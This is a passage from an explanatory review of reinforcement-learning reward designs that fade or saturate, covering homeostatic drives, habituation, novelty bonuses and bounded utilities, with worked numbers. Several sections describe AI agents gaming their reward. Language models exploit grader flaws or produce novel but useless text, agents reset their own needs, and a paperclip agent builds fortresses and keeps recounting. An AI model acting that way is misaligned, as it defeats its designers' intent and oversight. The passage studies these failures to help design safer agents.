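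Even when all three conditions hold, the formula limits gains but not losses. An agent with a need of 0.8 can gain at most 0.64, but if its need rose to 10, it would lose more than 99. So the agent might still find extreme measures worthwhile if they prevented a severe shortage.

### Reward-seeking and stability

The discounted sum also leads to Keramati and Gutkin's main result. For any path that ends at the set point, the last drive is zero, and

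return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of its later drives. The policy that collects the most reward is therefore also the policy that keeps the agent closest to its set point over time. The proof applies to the best possible policy, so it does not guarantee that a trained agent will be stable.

The result holds only if the discount factor γ is below 1. Without discounting, an agent that lets its need grow from 0.8 to 1.2 loses 0.80, then gains 1.44 when it eats its fill. Its total is 0.64, the same as if it had eaten at once. With γ at 0.9, the delay reduces the total to about 0.50. Discounting, which usually makes an agent impatient, here gives it a reason to stay healthy on the way. This effect weakens as γ approaches 1. At 0.99, an extra unit of drive for one step reduces the total by only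 about 0.01, although a designer can compensate by scaling up all the rewards.

A simpler reward would be the negative of the agent's current drive at every step. This has the same best policy, but some rewards make that policy easier to learn than others. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards and found that rewarding the fall in the drive worked best. This is probably because the agent receives a positive reward as soon as it makes progress.

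Keramati and Gutkin also asked whether an agent must come close to death to learn that extreme needs are bad. They simulated 100,000 agents that started with no knowledge, 30 units from the set point, and moved one unit at a time. Over 1,500 steps, none strayed more than 61 units away. An agent that wanders at random soon retraces some of its steps, and by then it has learned which direction made things worse. This protection would be much weaker for an agent that could do great damage in a single step.

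### Wrapping any reward in a feedback loop

Many tasks given to AI agents lack the natural set point that hunger has. In 2022, Millidge proposed adding a similar feedback loop to any base reward, so that the more an agent succeeds, the less reward it gets for continuing, until the reward becomes negative. If each of the agent's goals has such a loop, the agent should turn to another goal before taking any one to an extreme. Millidge argued that a small version of this problem had already arisen in evolution, because a fixed reward for eating keeps an animal healthy while food is scarce but kills it when there is a surplus.

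A wrapper could give a reward of 1 − u/20 for each berry, where u is the number gathered so far that day. The first berry earns 1, the eleventh 0.5 and the twenty-first nothing, and the agent loses points for any more. If u returns to zero overnight, the agent can earn at most 10.5 points each day. This wrapper therefore limits the rate of reward, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's formula limits the total. The agent loses no points when its appetite recovers, so it would gain from any way of resetting u early. *Satisfied, Not Solving* tests agents that can reset their own needs.

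Millidge acknowledged that the loop would take a lot of tuning. The designer has to choose where the reward starts to fade and how steeply, and the fading has to begin before the agent reaches situations in which the base reward is a poor guide. If the wrapper used 2,000 instead of 20, and the field held 500 berries, the last berry would still earn 0.75. The designer also needs some way to estimate when the agent has gone too far. A loop that works well in one environment may fail in another, as some evolved loops have. Millidge noted that people almost never harm themselves by drinking too much water, but that many overeat now that rich food is plentiful.

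Reinforcement learning theory mostly assumes a fixed reward function. Millidge observed that a reward that fades can fit this assumption if the designer writes it as a fixed function r(x,u), where x is the state of the world and u is the agent's internal state. Eating a berry when hungry and eating one when full are then different situations, each with its own unchanging reward. Since u depends on what the agent has done before, r(x,u) is in effect a reward for whole histories. Millidge concluded that any gain in safety comes from the negative feedback, and that describing the reward as changing or fixed makes no difference.

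On this description, a homeostatic agent can still be a maximizer. It maximizes a function for which more berries are not always better.

Keramati and Gutkin had suggested combining internal and external states in much the same way, but warned that there would be too many combinations to learn in practice. A field of 100 squares, with ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst, gives 10,000 situations. Neural networks have since made the problem more manageable, because they can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes homeostatic agents that learn from images and others that work in real-world systems.

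### Present needs and future needs

An agent can use r(x,u) with or without foresight. A short-sighted agent values everything, including future rewards, by its present need u. When it is full, it places no value on berries now or later, so it rests. An agent with foresight predicts how u will change and values tomorrow's berries by how hungry it expects to be then.

Suppose both agents are full tonight, will wake with a need of 0.8, and will find nothing to pick in the morning. Four stored portions are worth nothing to the first agent. If γ is 0.9 per day, they are worth 0.9 × 0.64, or about 0.58, to the second. The second agent therefore has a reason to gather while full and to secure its future supplies.

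Keramati and Gutkin saw foresight as an advantage of the theory, because animals act before a need arises. They cite an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance.

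The formula determines how much an agent should warm itself before a cold spell that it knows will lower its temperature by 2 degrees. If it does nothing, it will be 0 and then 2 degrees from its set point, and the squares of these distances add up to 4. If it first warms itself by 1 degree, it will be 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, and the squares add up to 2. With γ just below 1, the best plan is to warm up by about half the expected loss. If γ equals 1, all the plans earn the same total, so the agent has no reason to prepare.

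An agent with foresight may make a need worse on purpose. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, in which the body moves away from its normal temperature to fight an infection and so recovers sooner. Such an agent is harder to supervise. If it keeps gathering when it is full, its drive may have failed to fade, or the drive may be working normally while the agent prepares for a shortage. A short-sighted agent is easier to interpret but would be poor at any work that requires preparation.

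### When fading increases pursuit

Homeostatic rewards depend on how far the agent's state is from a set point, so the agent has less to gain as it gets closer. Other rewards depend on how much the agent receives relative to what it has come to expect. These fade through habituation, which can make the agent pursue its goal harder.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to good fortune so quickly, and whether this has any benefit. They gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

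felt reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the number of points the task gives, and Q is the agent's current estimate of the long-run value of its action. The second part makes the agent habituate, since the same points add less to the felt reward as Q rises. The third part compares the points with an aspiration level, ρ (rho), which the researchers set. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each part counts. Dubey and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and judged each agent by the points it actually earned.

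In the main experiments, an agent searched a seven-by-seven grid for a square with food and earned one point for every step it spent on that square. The table gives the average points earned by the best agent of each type.

| Where the food was | Task points only | Habituation only | Aspiration only | Habituation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one place for all 2,500 steps | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
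| In a new place every 1,250 steps, for 5,000 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level helped because it made every empty square disappointing, so squares the agent had not yet visited looked better. Habituation helped mainly when the food moved. In a simpler world with four squares, an agent rewarded only with points came to value the food square at up to 100 and kept waiting there long after the food had gone. An agent with both habituation and an aspiration level valued the square at about 1 and soon left. Habituation made the agent less attached to one source of food without weakening its pursuit of food in general. In the grid with moving food, the agent with both features collected more than three times as much as the one rewarded only with points.

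A simpler formula shows how habituation can drive an agent to seek more and more. The felt reward is r − e, where r is the day's reward and e is the agent's expectation, which moves halfway towards r after each day. If e starts at zero and the agent gathers ten berries a day, the felt reward is 10 on the first day, 5 on the second and 2.5 on the third. To feel a reward of 10 every day, the agent must gather 10, 15, 20 and then 25 berries.

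This sum also telescopes. Each day's felt reward is twice the rise in e, so the total is twice the overall rise in e. The homeostatic total has a ceiling because a drive cannot fall below zero, but an expectation can rise without limit, so a habituating agent can always gain more reward by finding more berries than it is used to.

Dubey and colleagues found something similar when they gave agents ten slot machines whose average payouts kept changing. The most successful agent had an aspiration level that began at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at every step. It earned 34,609 points on average, compared with 32,220 for an agent rewarded only for points and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration level, though results varied widely from run to run. Its felt reward declined throughout, even as it outperformed the others. The researchers compare this to overconsumption, in which people keep acquiring more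 without becoming more satisfied.

High aspirations did not always help. When ten machines had nearly identical payouts, agents with an aspiration level earned no more than the others and felt worse. On a larger grid, where reaching the food sent the agent back to a distant square, some agents with a high aspiration level began to avoid the food. Their estimates of the empty starting squares had fallen so low that they took a detour to delay returning there. Adding habituation prevented this. Once an agent expected a starting square to be bad, getting zero points there was better than expected, which kept its estimate of the square from falling too low.

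### Sharing a partner's need

A homeostatic agent has no incentive to feed another agent unless the designer includes the other's need in its drive. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this with pairs of simulated agents. In the simplest version, one agent, the Possessor, controlled all the food and at each step could either eat or pass food to its Partner. Either agent could become hungry at any time, and the episode ended if either stayed hungry for ten steps in a row.

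A Possessor that looked after only its own need almost never shared. Letting it observe the Partner's hunger made no difference. The threat of an early end to the episode did not help either, presumably because a well-fed agent with a homeostatic reward has almost nothing left to gain from continuing. Sharing emerged only when the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

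D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

With squared needs, a coupled agent becomes more willing to share food as its own need falls. If the Possessor has a need of 0.2 and the Partner has a need of 0.8, a portion of 0.2 gives the Possessor a reward of 0.04 if it eats the food and 0.14 if it passes it on. If both have a need of 0.8, the reward is 0.28 for eating and still 0.14 for passing, so the Possessor feeds itself first.

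Coupled agents that could not observe the Partner's hunger passed food constantly as a precaution, while those that could observe it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it. In a larger world, where both agents moved freely and occasionally had accidents, coupled agents learned to carry food to a partner that was too weak to move.

Yoshida and Man then hid the Partner's energy level and let the Possessor see only an outward expression of it, as people read hunger or pain in a face. The Possessor learned what each expression meant by comparing its own expressions with its own energy level. In a world with five positions, the Possessor used this method to estimate the Partner's need and could also observe the estimate. Coupled pairs survived for 2,812 steps on average, while uncoupled pairs with the same information survived for 342. The method worked because the researchers had given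 both agents the same link between energy and expression, which an AI agent and a person would not have.

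## Exploration bonuses that shrink with repetition

Since the early 1990s, some reinforcement learning agents have received a novelty bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar situations that shrinks as they become familiar. Like habituation, and unlike the homeostatic reward, the bonus fades whether or not the agent has met any need. Engineers introduced it to help agents find rewards they would otherwise miss, and most want it to disappear once the agents have found them.

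### The problem of exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error must divide its time between using what it knows and finding out more. Suppose it has found berries on six of ten visits to the left-hand bush and on neither of two visits to the right-hand bush. If it always chooses the bush with the better record, it will never go back to the right-hand one, even if that bush has berries eight days out of ten and the agent was unlucky. If it keeps visiting both equally often, it spends half its time at the worse bush.

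The simplest way for an agent to explore is to act at random now and then. This works well when rewards are common. But if the only reward lies at the end of a path with twenty forks, random choices reach it about once in a million attempts.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a better rule, under which the agent treats every uncertain option as if it were about as good as it could plausibly be. A barely tested bush then looks attractive until the agent has tested it. In the simpler version of their method, the agent adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action:

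bonus = β / √N

N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that place, and β (beta) is a constant the designer chooses. The agent includes these bonuses when it plans ahead, so it will cross familiar ground to reach an unfamiliar place.

The square root in the bonus comes from a statistical bound on the error of an average. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the observed average after N visits is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.14 after 100 visits and 0.07 after 400, so halving it takes four times as many visits. A bonus that shrinks at the same rate keeps the agent coming back as long as another visit might change its choice.

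A bonus that shrinks faster than the square-root bonus can make the agent stop exploring too soon. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no method with a bonus of β/N or less can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. With β at 1, this bonus is only 0.01 after 100 visits, when the average may still be wrong by 0.14. For the square-root bonus, Strehl and Littman proved that the agent very probably acts almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps. They could not say when these exceptions would occur, because an agent may take a very long time to reach some parts of its world.

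Suppose β is 1 and the agent is in a place that also gives a steady task reward of 0.05 per step.

| Visits | Novelty bonus | Task reward | Bonus as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% |

The bonus and the task reward are equal at 400 visits, and after that the task reward is larger. Doubling β would delay the crossover to 1,600 visits. The bonuses over N visits add up to roughly 2√N, about 39 after 400 visits and 199 after 10,000. Unlike the return from a homeostatic reward, this sum grows without limit, although the average bonus per step falls towards zero.

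### Worlds too large to count

A video game almost never shows exactly the same screen twice, so a plain count would treat nearly every screen as new. Researchers tested solutions on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. A player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards, and before 2016 most published agents scored close to zero.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate. Their method takes the current screen, shrunk to 42 by 42 grey pixels. A statistical model gives the probability p of seeing that screen, learns from it, and then gives a new probability p′ of seeing it again. If the screen is unfamiliar, learning from it raises the probability by a large proportion. The "pseudo-count" is

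N̂ = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If the model just counts screens, and this screen made up 3 of the last 10, then p is 3/10, p′ is 4/11 and the formula gives exactly 3. If the model generalizes across similar screens, a new screen's count also partly reflects similar screens the agent has already seen. With a bonus based on N̂, the agent learned to explore 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and its best run scored 6,600 points.

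Other methods reward the agent for failing to predict what it sees. Jürgen Schmidhuber published two such designs in 1991. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes them by what they reward. The first, which Schmidhuber described as implementing curiosity and boredom, rewards errors in predicting what will happen next. As the agent's model of the world improves, the errors shrink and so does the reward.

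The second approach rewards the agent for improving its predictions. The agent gains nothing from events it already predicts perfectly or can never learn to predict. The students in Geana and colleagues' study behaved similarly, staying longest in the games they could learn. But measuring improvement takes a lot of computation, and most later work has rewarded prediction error instead.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploration bonus computed from the current screen, the agent's action and the next screen. One network learns to infer the action from the two screens. It needs only the features that the agent's actions affect, so it doesn't need to represent leaves moving in a breeze. A second network predicts those features for the next screen, and the bonus is proportional to its squared error.

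With no other reward, an agent using this method crossed a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. Pathak and colleagues did not test the method on Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues tested a related bonus on that game, based on predicting random features of the next screen, and their agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 without any bonus.

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced, calculates the bonus from only the screen the agent has reached. A network with random, fixed settings turns the screen into a list of numbers. A second network is trained on the screens the agent visits to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists, which is small for screens like those already visited and large for others. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for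 human players, and the best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

A very powerful learner might match the fixed network's output on every possible screen, and then nothing would look new. Burda and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits and found that ordinary training did not generalize that far.

Better bonuses explain only part of these gains. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses on the same agent, each with 200 million frames of play. With pseudo-counts, the agent scored about 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, as good as with the newer bonuses, although the test left out some techniques that Burda and colleagues had used alongside theirs. On most of the other hard games, the bonuses did no better than occasional random actions, and on easy games they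 often lowered the score.

### Novelty that comes back

In most of these methods, novelty decays permanently. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) combines this decay with novelty that resets every episode, which in a game is one play-through. Within an episode, the bonus is about 1/√n, where n is the number of similar situations since the episode began. The agent's memory is empty at the start of the next episode, so a room it has entered thousands of times earns the full bonus again. This resembles the spontaneous recovery of a habituated response.

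A second signal, based on random network distillation, measures how new a situation is over the whole of training. It multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5. This factor falls as the world becomes familiar, but never below 1, so the combined bonus never disappears.

The researchers wanted an agent that could stop exploring, so they trained one network to follow many policies, each with a different weight on the bonus, including one with a weight of zero. A user can select that policy to get an agent that pursues only the task reward. The method averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, a game in which no earlier agent had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-crafted features. Episodic novelty also outperformed a satiating need to explore in tests reported in *Satisfied, Not Solving*.

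### Bonuses that never fade, or fade too soon

A bonus based on prediction error fades only if errors shrink with experience, and they may not if the world contains randomness. Suppose an agent watches coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is always 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. If that error is its bonus, it receives five times the task reward of 0.05 for as long as it keeps watching. Schmidhuber's improvement reward would soon fall to zero, because watching more tosses doesn't reduce the error.

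Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after a screen of static that never becomes familiar. Counting does not avoid it, because every pattern of static is a new screen. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested curious agents in a world with a television whose channel they could change. The television greatly slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the task reward.

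The problem also arises without a television. Burda and colleagues saw the agent that averaged 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge move back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent standing in a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. Ignoring whatever the agent cannot influence would probably not have helped, because the agent's position depends partly on its own actions.

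Random network distillation avoids this trap because the correct answer depends only on the screen, with no randomness. A count bonus that fades can still favour an uninformative display. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. In one, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then a display turns off. In the other, the display keeps showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows.

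Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the count bonus chooses the display. The bonus shrinks more slowly when visits are spread across more symbols. With β at 1, 400 visits to one symbol yield a total bonus of about 39, while 100 visits to each of four symbols yield about 74. Viteri and colleagues also proved that some rewards do favour the better explorer, including the undiscounted total information gained about which world the agent is in, when the number of possible worlds is finite.

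The opposite failure occurs when a bonus fades before the agent has finished exploring an area. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore*. Their example is an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, wanders into the eastern one by chance, and explores all of that. The unexplored half still offers a large bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the way there. It has probably also forgotten the route, because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. *First return, then explore* (2020) explains that the agent then has no incentive to return.

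Strehl and Littman's agent would be less vulnerable, because it keeps a count for every place and plans routes to those with low counts. Letting the bonus recover slowly might not help an agent without such a record, since it could repeat the same fruitless cycle. Ecoffet and colleagues instead had their agent store promising positions, return to one of them, and only then explore. Every stored position always had some chance of being selected. The agent averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods of this type, but it was helped by a training version of the game that could jump straight back to a stored position.

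Detachment would also affect an agent whose interest in its work faded. The agent could leave a job half done because reaching the rest meant going through steps that no longer gave any reward.

### What remains when the novelty has gone

Agents with a novelty bonus learn from a sum:

total reward = task reward + β × novelty

Repetition shrinks the exploration bonus but not the task reward. Eventually, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write, "learning is only driven by extrinsic rewards", meaning task rewards. They call this sensible because the purpose of the bonus is to raise the task score. The shrinking bonus therefore removes a distraction from maximizing task reward and does not limit how much of that reward the agent pursues.

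Suppose the berry-gathering program receives a novelty bonus and, while wandering, finds a gap in the hedge. The neighbour's field earns it a bonus at first, which fades as the field becomes familiar. Every berry in both fields still earns one point after that, so the program strips them both. Without the bonus, it might never have found the gap. This is close to what Yudkowsky expects of an efficient maximizer.

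Engineers generally treat any remaining bonus as a defect. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias a trained agent away from the best policy. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents a way to rewrite any bonus so that it cannot change which policies are best, even before it fades. A permanent bonus would take some of the agent's time away from the task, but how much would depend on the novelty available, not on how much of the task the agent had already done.

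A fading bonus restrains behaviour that depends on the bonus alone. Burda and colleagues trained some agents on Montezuma's Revenge without any task reward. These agents collected keys and opened doors because this led to new rooms, and their scores rose. Once the actions became repetitive, the agents had no incentive to continue, and their scores did not stay high.

Boredom may lead an agent toward danger. Agents trained on both the game's reward and an exploration bonus often collected everything they could reliably get, then kept playing with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and so are rare in the agent's experience. By the same reasoning, the places that people try hardest to keep an agent out of would stay novel longest.

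The result would be different if the decay applied to the task reward. If the Nth berry earned 1/√N points, the 400th would earn 0.05, and an agent that could earn slightly more by doing something else would stop there. As with the logarithmic utility of berries, an agent with nothing else to do would carry on. If the Nth berry earned 1/N² points instead, the total could never exceed about 1.64.

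The designer would also have to decide what to count. If each field had its own count, the decay would push the agent into its neighbours' fields, much as a varied meal leads people to eat more. A single count for all berries would avoid this.

If that count never resets, an agent that has gathered 10,000 berries has little reason to gather any tomorrow, however much its owner needs them. If it resets every morning, the agent has a daily appetite, like the one Millidge's proposed feedback loop produces.

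### Novelty bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have been adding novelty bonuses when they train language models. Typically, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program rewards the correct ones. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) notes that existing methods often explore too little, because the number of possible texts is enormous and rewards are rare. Its theory starts from the count-based rule for slot machines.

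Texts are even harder to count than screens. *CDE* (2025) tried turning each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers and sorting the lists into the cells of a grid. This did not separate different patterns of reasoning well enough, so it used the model's own measure of novelty instead. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes a bonus computed from the model's internal activity, without training extra networks.

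A language model can easily earn a novelty bonus by producing text that is new but useless. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. To prevent this, the method in *CDE* caps the bonus relative to the task reward. The method in *ExTra* (2026) compares each answer with a memory of earlier ones and gives a bonus only if the answer is correct.

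*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits the bonus to correct answers. The bonus is at most 0.2 and favours answers that are surprising under a frozen copy of the model. Because the copy never changes, repeating an answer does not make it less surprising. The researchers wanted this stability because a measure based on the changing model would drift towards whatever the model already did well.

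Giving the bonus only for correct answers prevents a model from earning it through novelty alone, but "correct" here means that the grading program accepted the answer. A new way to exploit a flaw in that program can earn both the task reward and the bonus. The bonus could then help a model find more ways to cheat, just as it could help the berry program find the gap in the hedge.

Too little exploration can also entrench reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents in text versions of small grid worlds designed to test safety. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the agents found strategies that earned some reward and settled on them before discovering safer ones. A small reward for more random behaviour had no effect, and a large one made training unstable.

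Shrinking the bonus with repetition does help stop an agent from pursuing the bonus at the expense of the task, but it doesn't stop an agent from pursuing the task too hard. One experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* gave a constant bonus for events such as picking up a key, however often they happened. In all 20 runs, the agent repeated the rewarded events for their own sake, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. If the bonus had been divided by the square root of the count, the total bonus for those pick-ups would have equalled that for only 33 at the full rate.

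The same measurement can restrain an agent if the designer subtracts it from the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring model picks the best. As N grows, the winner is more likely to be an answer the scoring model overrates, another example of Goodhart's law. The researchers trained a network to predict certain features of familiar answers and used its error on each new answer as a penalty. Unfamiliar answers then had to score much higher to win, and reward hacking fell.

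This penalty discourages the agent from going where its reward is least reliable. It does not fade, because the network finishes training before anyone uses it. If the network kept training on the answers it checked, strange answers would gradually become familiar and the penalty would weaken, just as the bird's reaction weakens when the bangs are mild and frequent.

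## Utilities with diminishing returns or an upper limit

A novelty bonus that fades leaves the value of the task itself unchanged. A designer can restrain an agent's pursuit of the task by choosing a utility function in which each further success adds less utility, adds almost none beyond some point, or eventually reduces it.

### Three shapes

Let x be the number of units of a good that the agent has. The utility ln(1 + x) has diminishing returns and no upper limit, while 1 − e^(−x) has an upper limit of 1. The utility −(x − T)² is an upside-down U that peaks at a target T. The table shows how much utility particular units add when T = 5.

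| Utility | 1st unit | 5th unit | 6th unit | 10th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + x) | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 0.63 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.00008 |
| −(x − 5)² | 9 | 1 | −1 | −9 |

If further units cost nothing, only the third utility gives the agent a reason to stop. The bounded one always rises a little more.

These curves also affect how an agent divides its effort. Take an agent with 10 units of effort to split between two goals, where each unit of effort produces one unit of the good and the designer has weighted the goals 1 and 1.1. A linear sum is highest when all 10 units go to the second goal. With logarithms, the agent maximizes

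ln(1 + a) + 1.1 × ln(1 + b), where a + b = 10

At the best split, a little more effort adds the same utility to either goal, so 1/(1 + a) = 1.1/(1 + b). The first goal then gets about 4.7 units of effort and the second about 5.3.

Mistakes in the weights therefore do less damage. If the second weight should have been 0.9, the linear agent has put all its effort into the wrong goal. The agent with logarithms should have split its effort 5.3 to 4.7, so it has put only about 0.6 units into the wrong goal.

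With 20 units of effort, though, the agent with logarithmic utilities would use all 20. An agent with a target of 5 for each goal would use 10 and leave the rest unused.

### Pihlakas's case for several targets

One formula that Pihlakas suggests for agents with several set points, or targets, is

reward = −[w₁(target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂(target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

where each w is a weight. He argues that too much of a good thing usually harms the very goal it was meant to serve, as with food or warmth, so a utility that always rises misdescribes what people want.

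Squaring the deviations penalizes one large deviation more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. A single deviation of 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four deviations of 1 add 4 in total. An agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one goal by excelling at another, and overshooting the other goal would also add to the penalty.

Pihlakas also expects such an agent to rest after finishing a task. Asked for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and stops, as long as its other quantities are near their targets. It then has little to lose if people interrupt it or change a target. At 98 paperclips, it can gain at most 4 units of utility by continuing, whereas a maximizer that expects to make another million paperclips would lose all of them if interrupted.

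The stakes are small only near the target. An agent with no paperclips yet faces a penalty of 10,000, because the penalty is the square of the shortfall. Pihlakas acknowledges that an agent with an unreachable target might do a lot of harm trying to reach it, and that an outsider could manipulate an agent by pushing one of its quantities far out of range. He proposes diminishing returns for goals with no natural target, such as saving money. He adds that safety goals need a limit too, or an agent might use all its resources to confirm that it has done no harm.

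A designer could keep the utility bounded with e^(−(x − T)²), a bell curve that always lies between 0 and 1. But an agent far from its target would then have almost no reason to move closer. From five units away, moving one unit closer adds about a ten-millionth to the utility.

### Trade-offs in simulated worlds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) tested curved utilities on learning agents in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. A strict maximin rule judges each action by the goal it serves worst. Their softer version transforms the score for each goal and adds up the results. Their preferred transformation is ln(1 + x) for positive scores and 1 − e^(−x) for negative ones. A score of −3 counts as −19.1, and offsetting it would take a score of nearly 200 million on another goal.

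The researchers compared this rule with a linear sum and with a threshold rule, under which the agent brings its safety score up to a fixed level before pursuing the task. The agents moved around small grids, carrying bottles, opening doors or getting past a box. The table gives average scores during learning, including penalties for lasting side effects. The agents' own rewards did not include these penalties.

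| World | Linear sum | Threshold | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles that break if dropped | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Doors to close again | −0.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Bottles that don't break | 28.8 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| A box in the way | −15.0 | 10.8 | −10.3 |

In the first three worlds, soft maximin and the threshold rule did equally well after training, so the differences between them come from mistakes made during training. In the fourth, the quickest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again. The soft maximin agent apparently did this often. Its score rose to 10.9 when the researchers multiplied its safety penalty by 10, but was only 3.8 when they multiplied the penalty by 100. Designers who use a curved utility still have to set the scale of each goal correctly.

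Another experiment had food at one end of a short corridor and drink at the other. The linear agent settled on one to avoid walking between them, while agents with curved utilities alternated. The researchers then added gold. When a step on the gold square yielded sixteen times as much as a step on the food square, the soft maximin agent spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps on gold, and an agent with a bounded utility spent about 40. Once gold was valuable enough, the bounded agent visited it less as its value rose further. The researchers count responsiveness to large rewards as an advantage of the logarithm, but it also means that a large enough reward can still attract the agent.

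Smith and colleagues warn of "decision paralysis" in agents with many goals. If every action harms at least one goal, doing nothing may score best. The agent's curved utility may also rule out an action that a linear sum would have chosen, leaving it with no usable plan. In that case, they suggest that the agent ask a person for help.

### Three routes back to extremes

An agent with a limited goal may still act without limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in his book *Superintelligence* with an agent that wants only a fixed number of paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to one of the book's chapters, uses ten. Once the agent seems to have made ten paperclips, it always does better by becoming more certain that it has than by stopping.

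An agent could have a utility of 1 if there are exactly ten paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that there are exactly ten. If that probability is 99.9%, a fortress around the paperclips that raised it to 99.99% would add 0.0009 to the expected utility. This tiny gain is enough to justify the fortress if the agent wants nothing else and effort doesn't lower its utility.

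The agent also has a reason to keep checking its count, because it may have miscounted, or its sensors or memory may be faulty. If each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the chance of an error falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, then to 0.00001, and never reaches zero. Every recount therefore adds some expected utility, and so does every better camera or larger computer that helps with the counting.

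Future needs can justify far more effort. Suppose the agent wants the ten paperclips to remain in place for 1,000 days, with a 0.1% chance of losing some each day. The chance that all ten survive is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A fortress that cut the daily risk to 0.001% would raise it to about 99%. This gain of 0.62 is almost 700 times the gain from the first fortress. Pihlakas replies that whoever ordered the paperclips will probably take them away, so the agent need not guard them. That reply works for tasks that end, but not for ongoing tasks such as keeping a hospital supplied with electricity.

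A utility that penalizes the squared distance from a target leaves these routes open, and squaring can strengthen the incentive to take them. With a target of ten paperclips, a 0.1% chance of losing them all lowers expected utility by 0.001 × 10², or 0.1. With a target of a million, the same chance lowers it by a billion.

### Charging for effort

The obvious remedy is to make effort costly. Let the ten-paperclip agent now maximize

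probability of success − 0.001 × hours of work

A twelve-minute recount subtracts 0.0002 from the agent's utility. The first recount adds 0.0009, so it is worthwhile. A second would add only 0.00009, so the agent stops after one. Building a fortress would take 10,000 hours and subtract 10, which is more than the whole task is worth. For the 1,000-day task, the agent might get a strongbox that takes 100 hours to make, which would subtract 0.1, but it still wouldn't build the fortress.

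Because success is worth at most 1, the agent never has a reason to plan more than 1,000 hours of work. Once success is 99.9% certain, it has no reason to plan more than one further hour.

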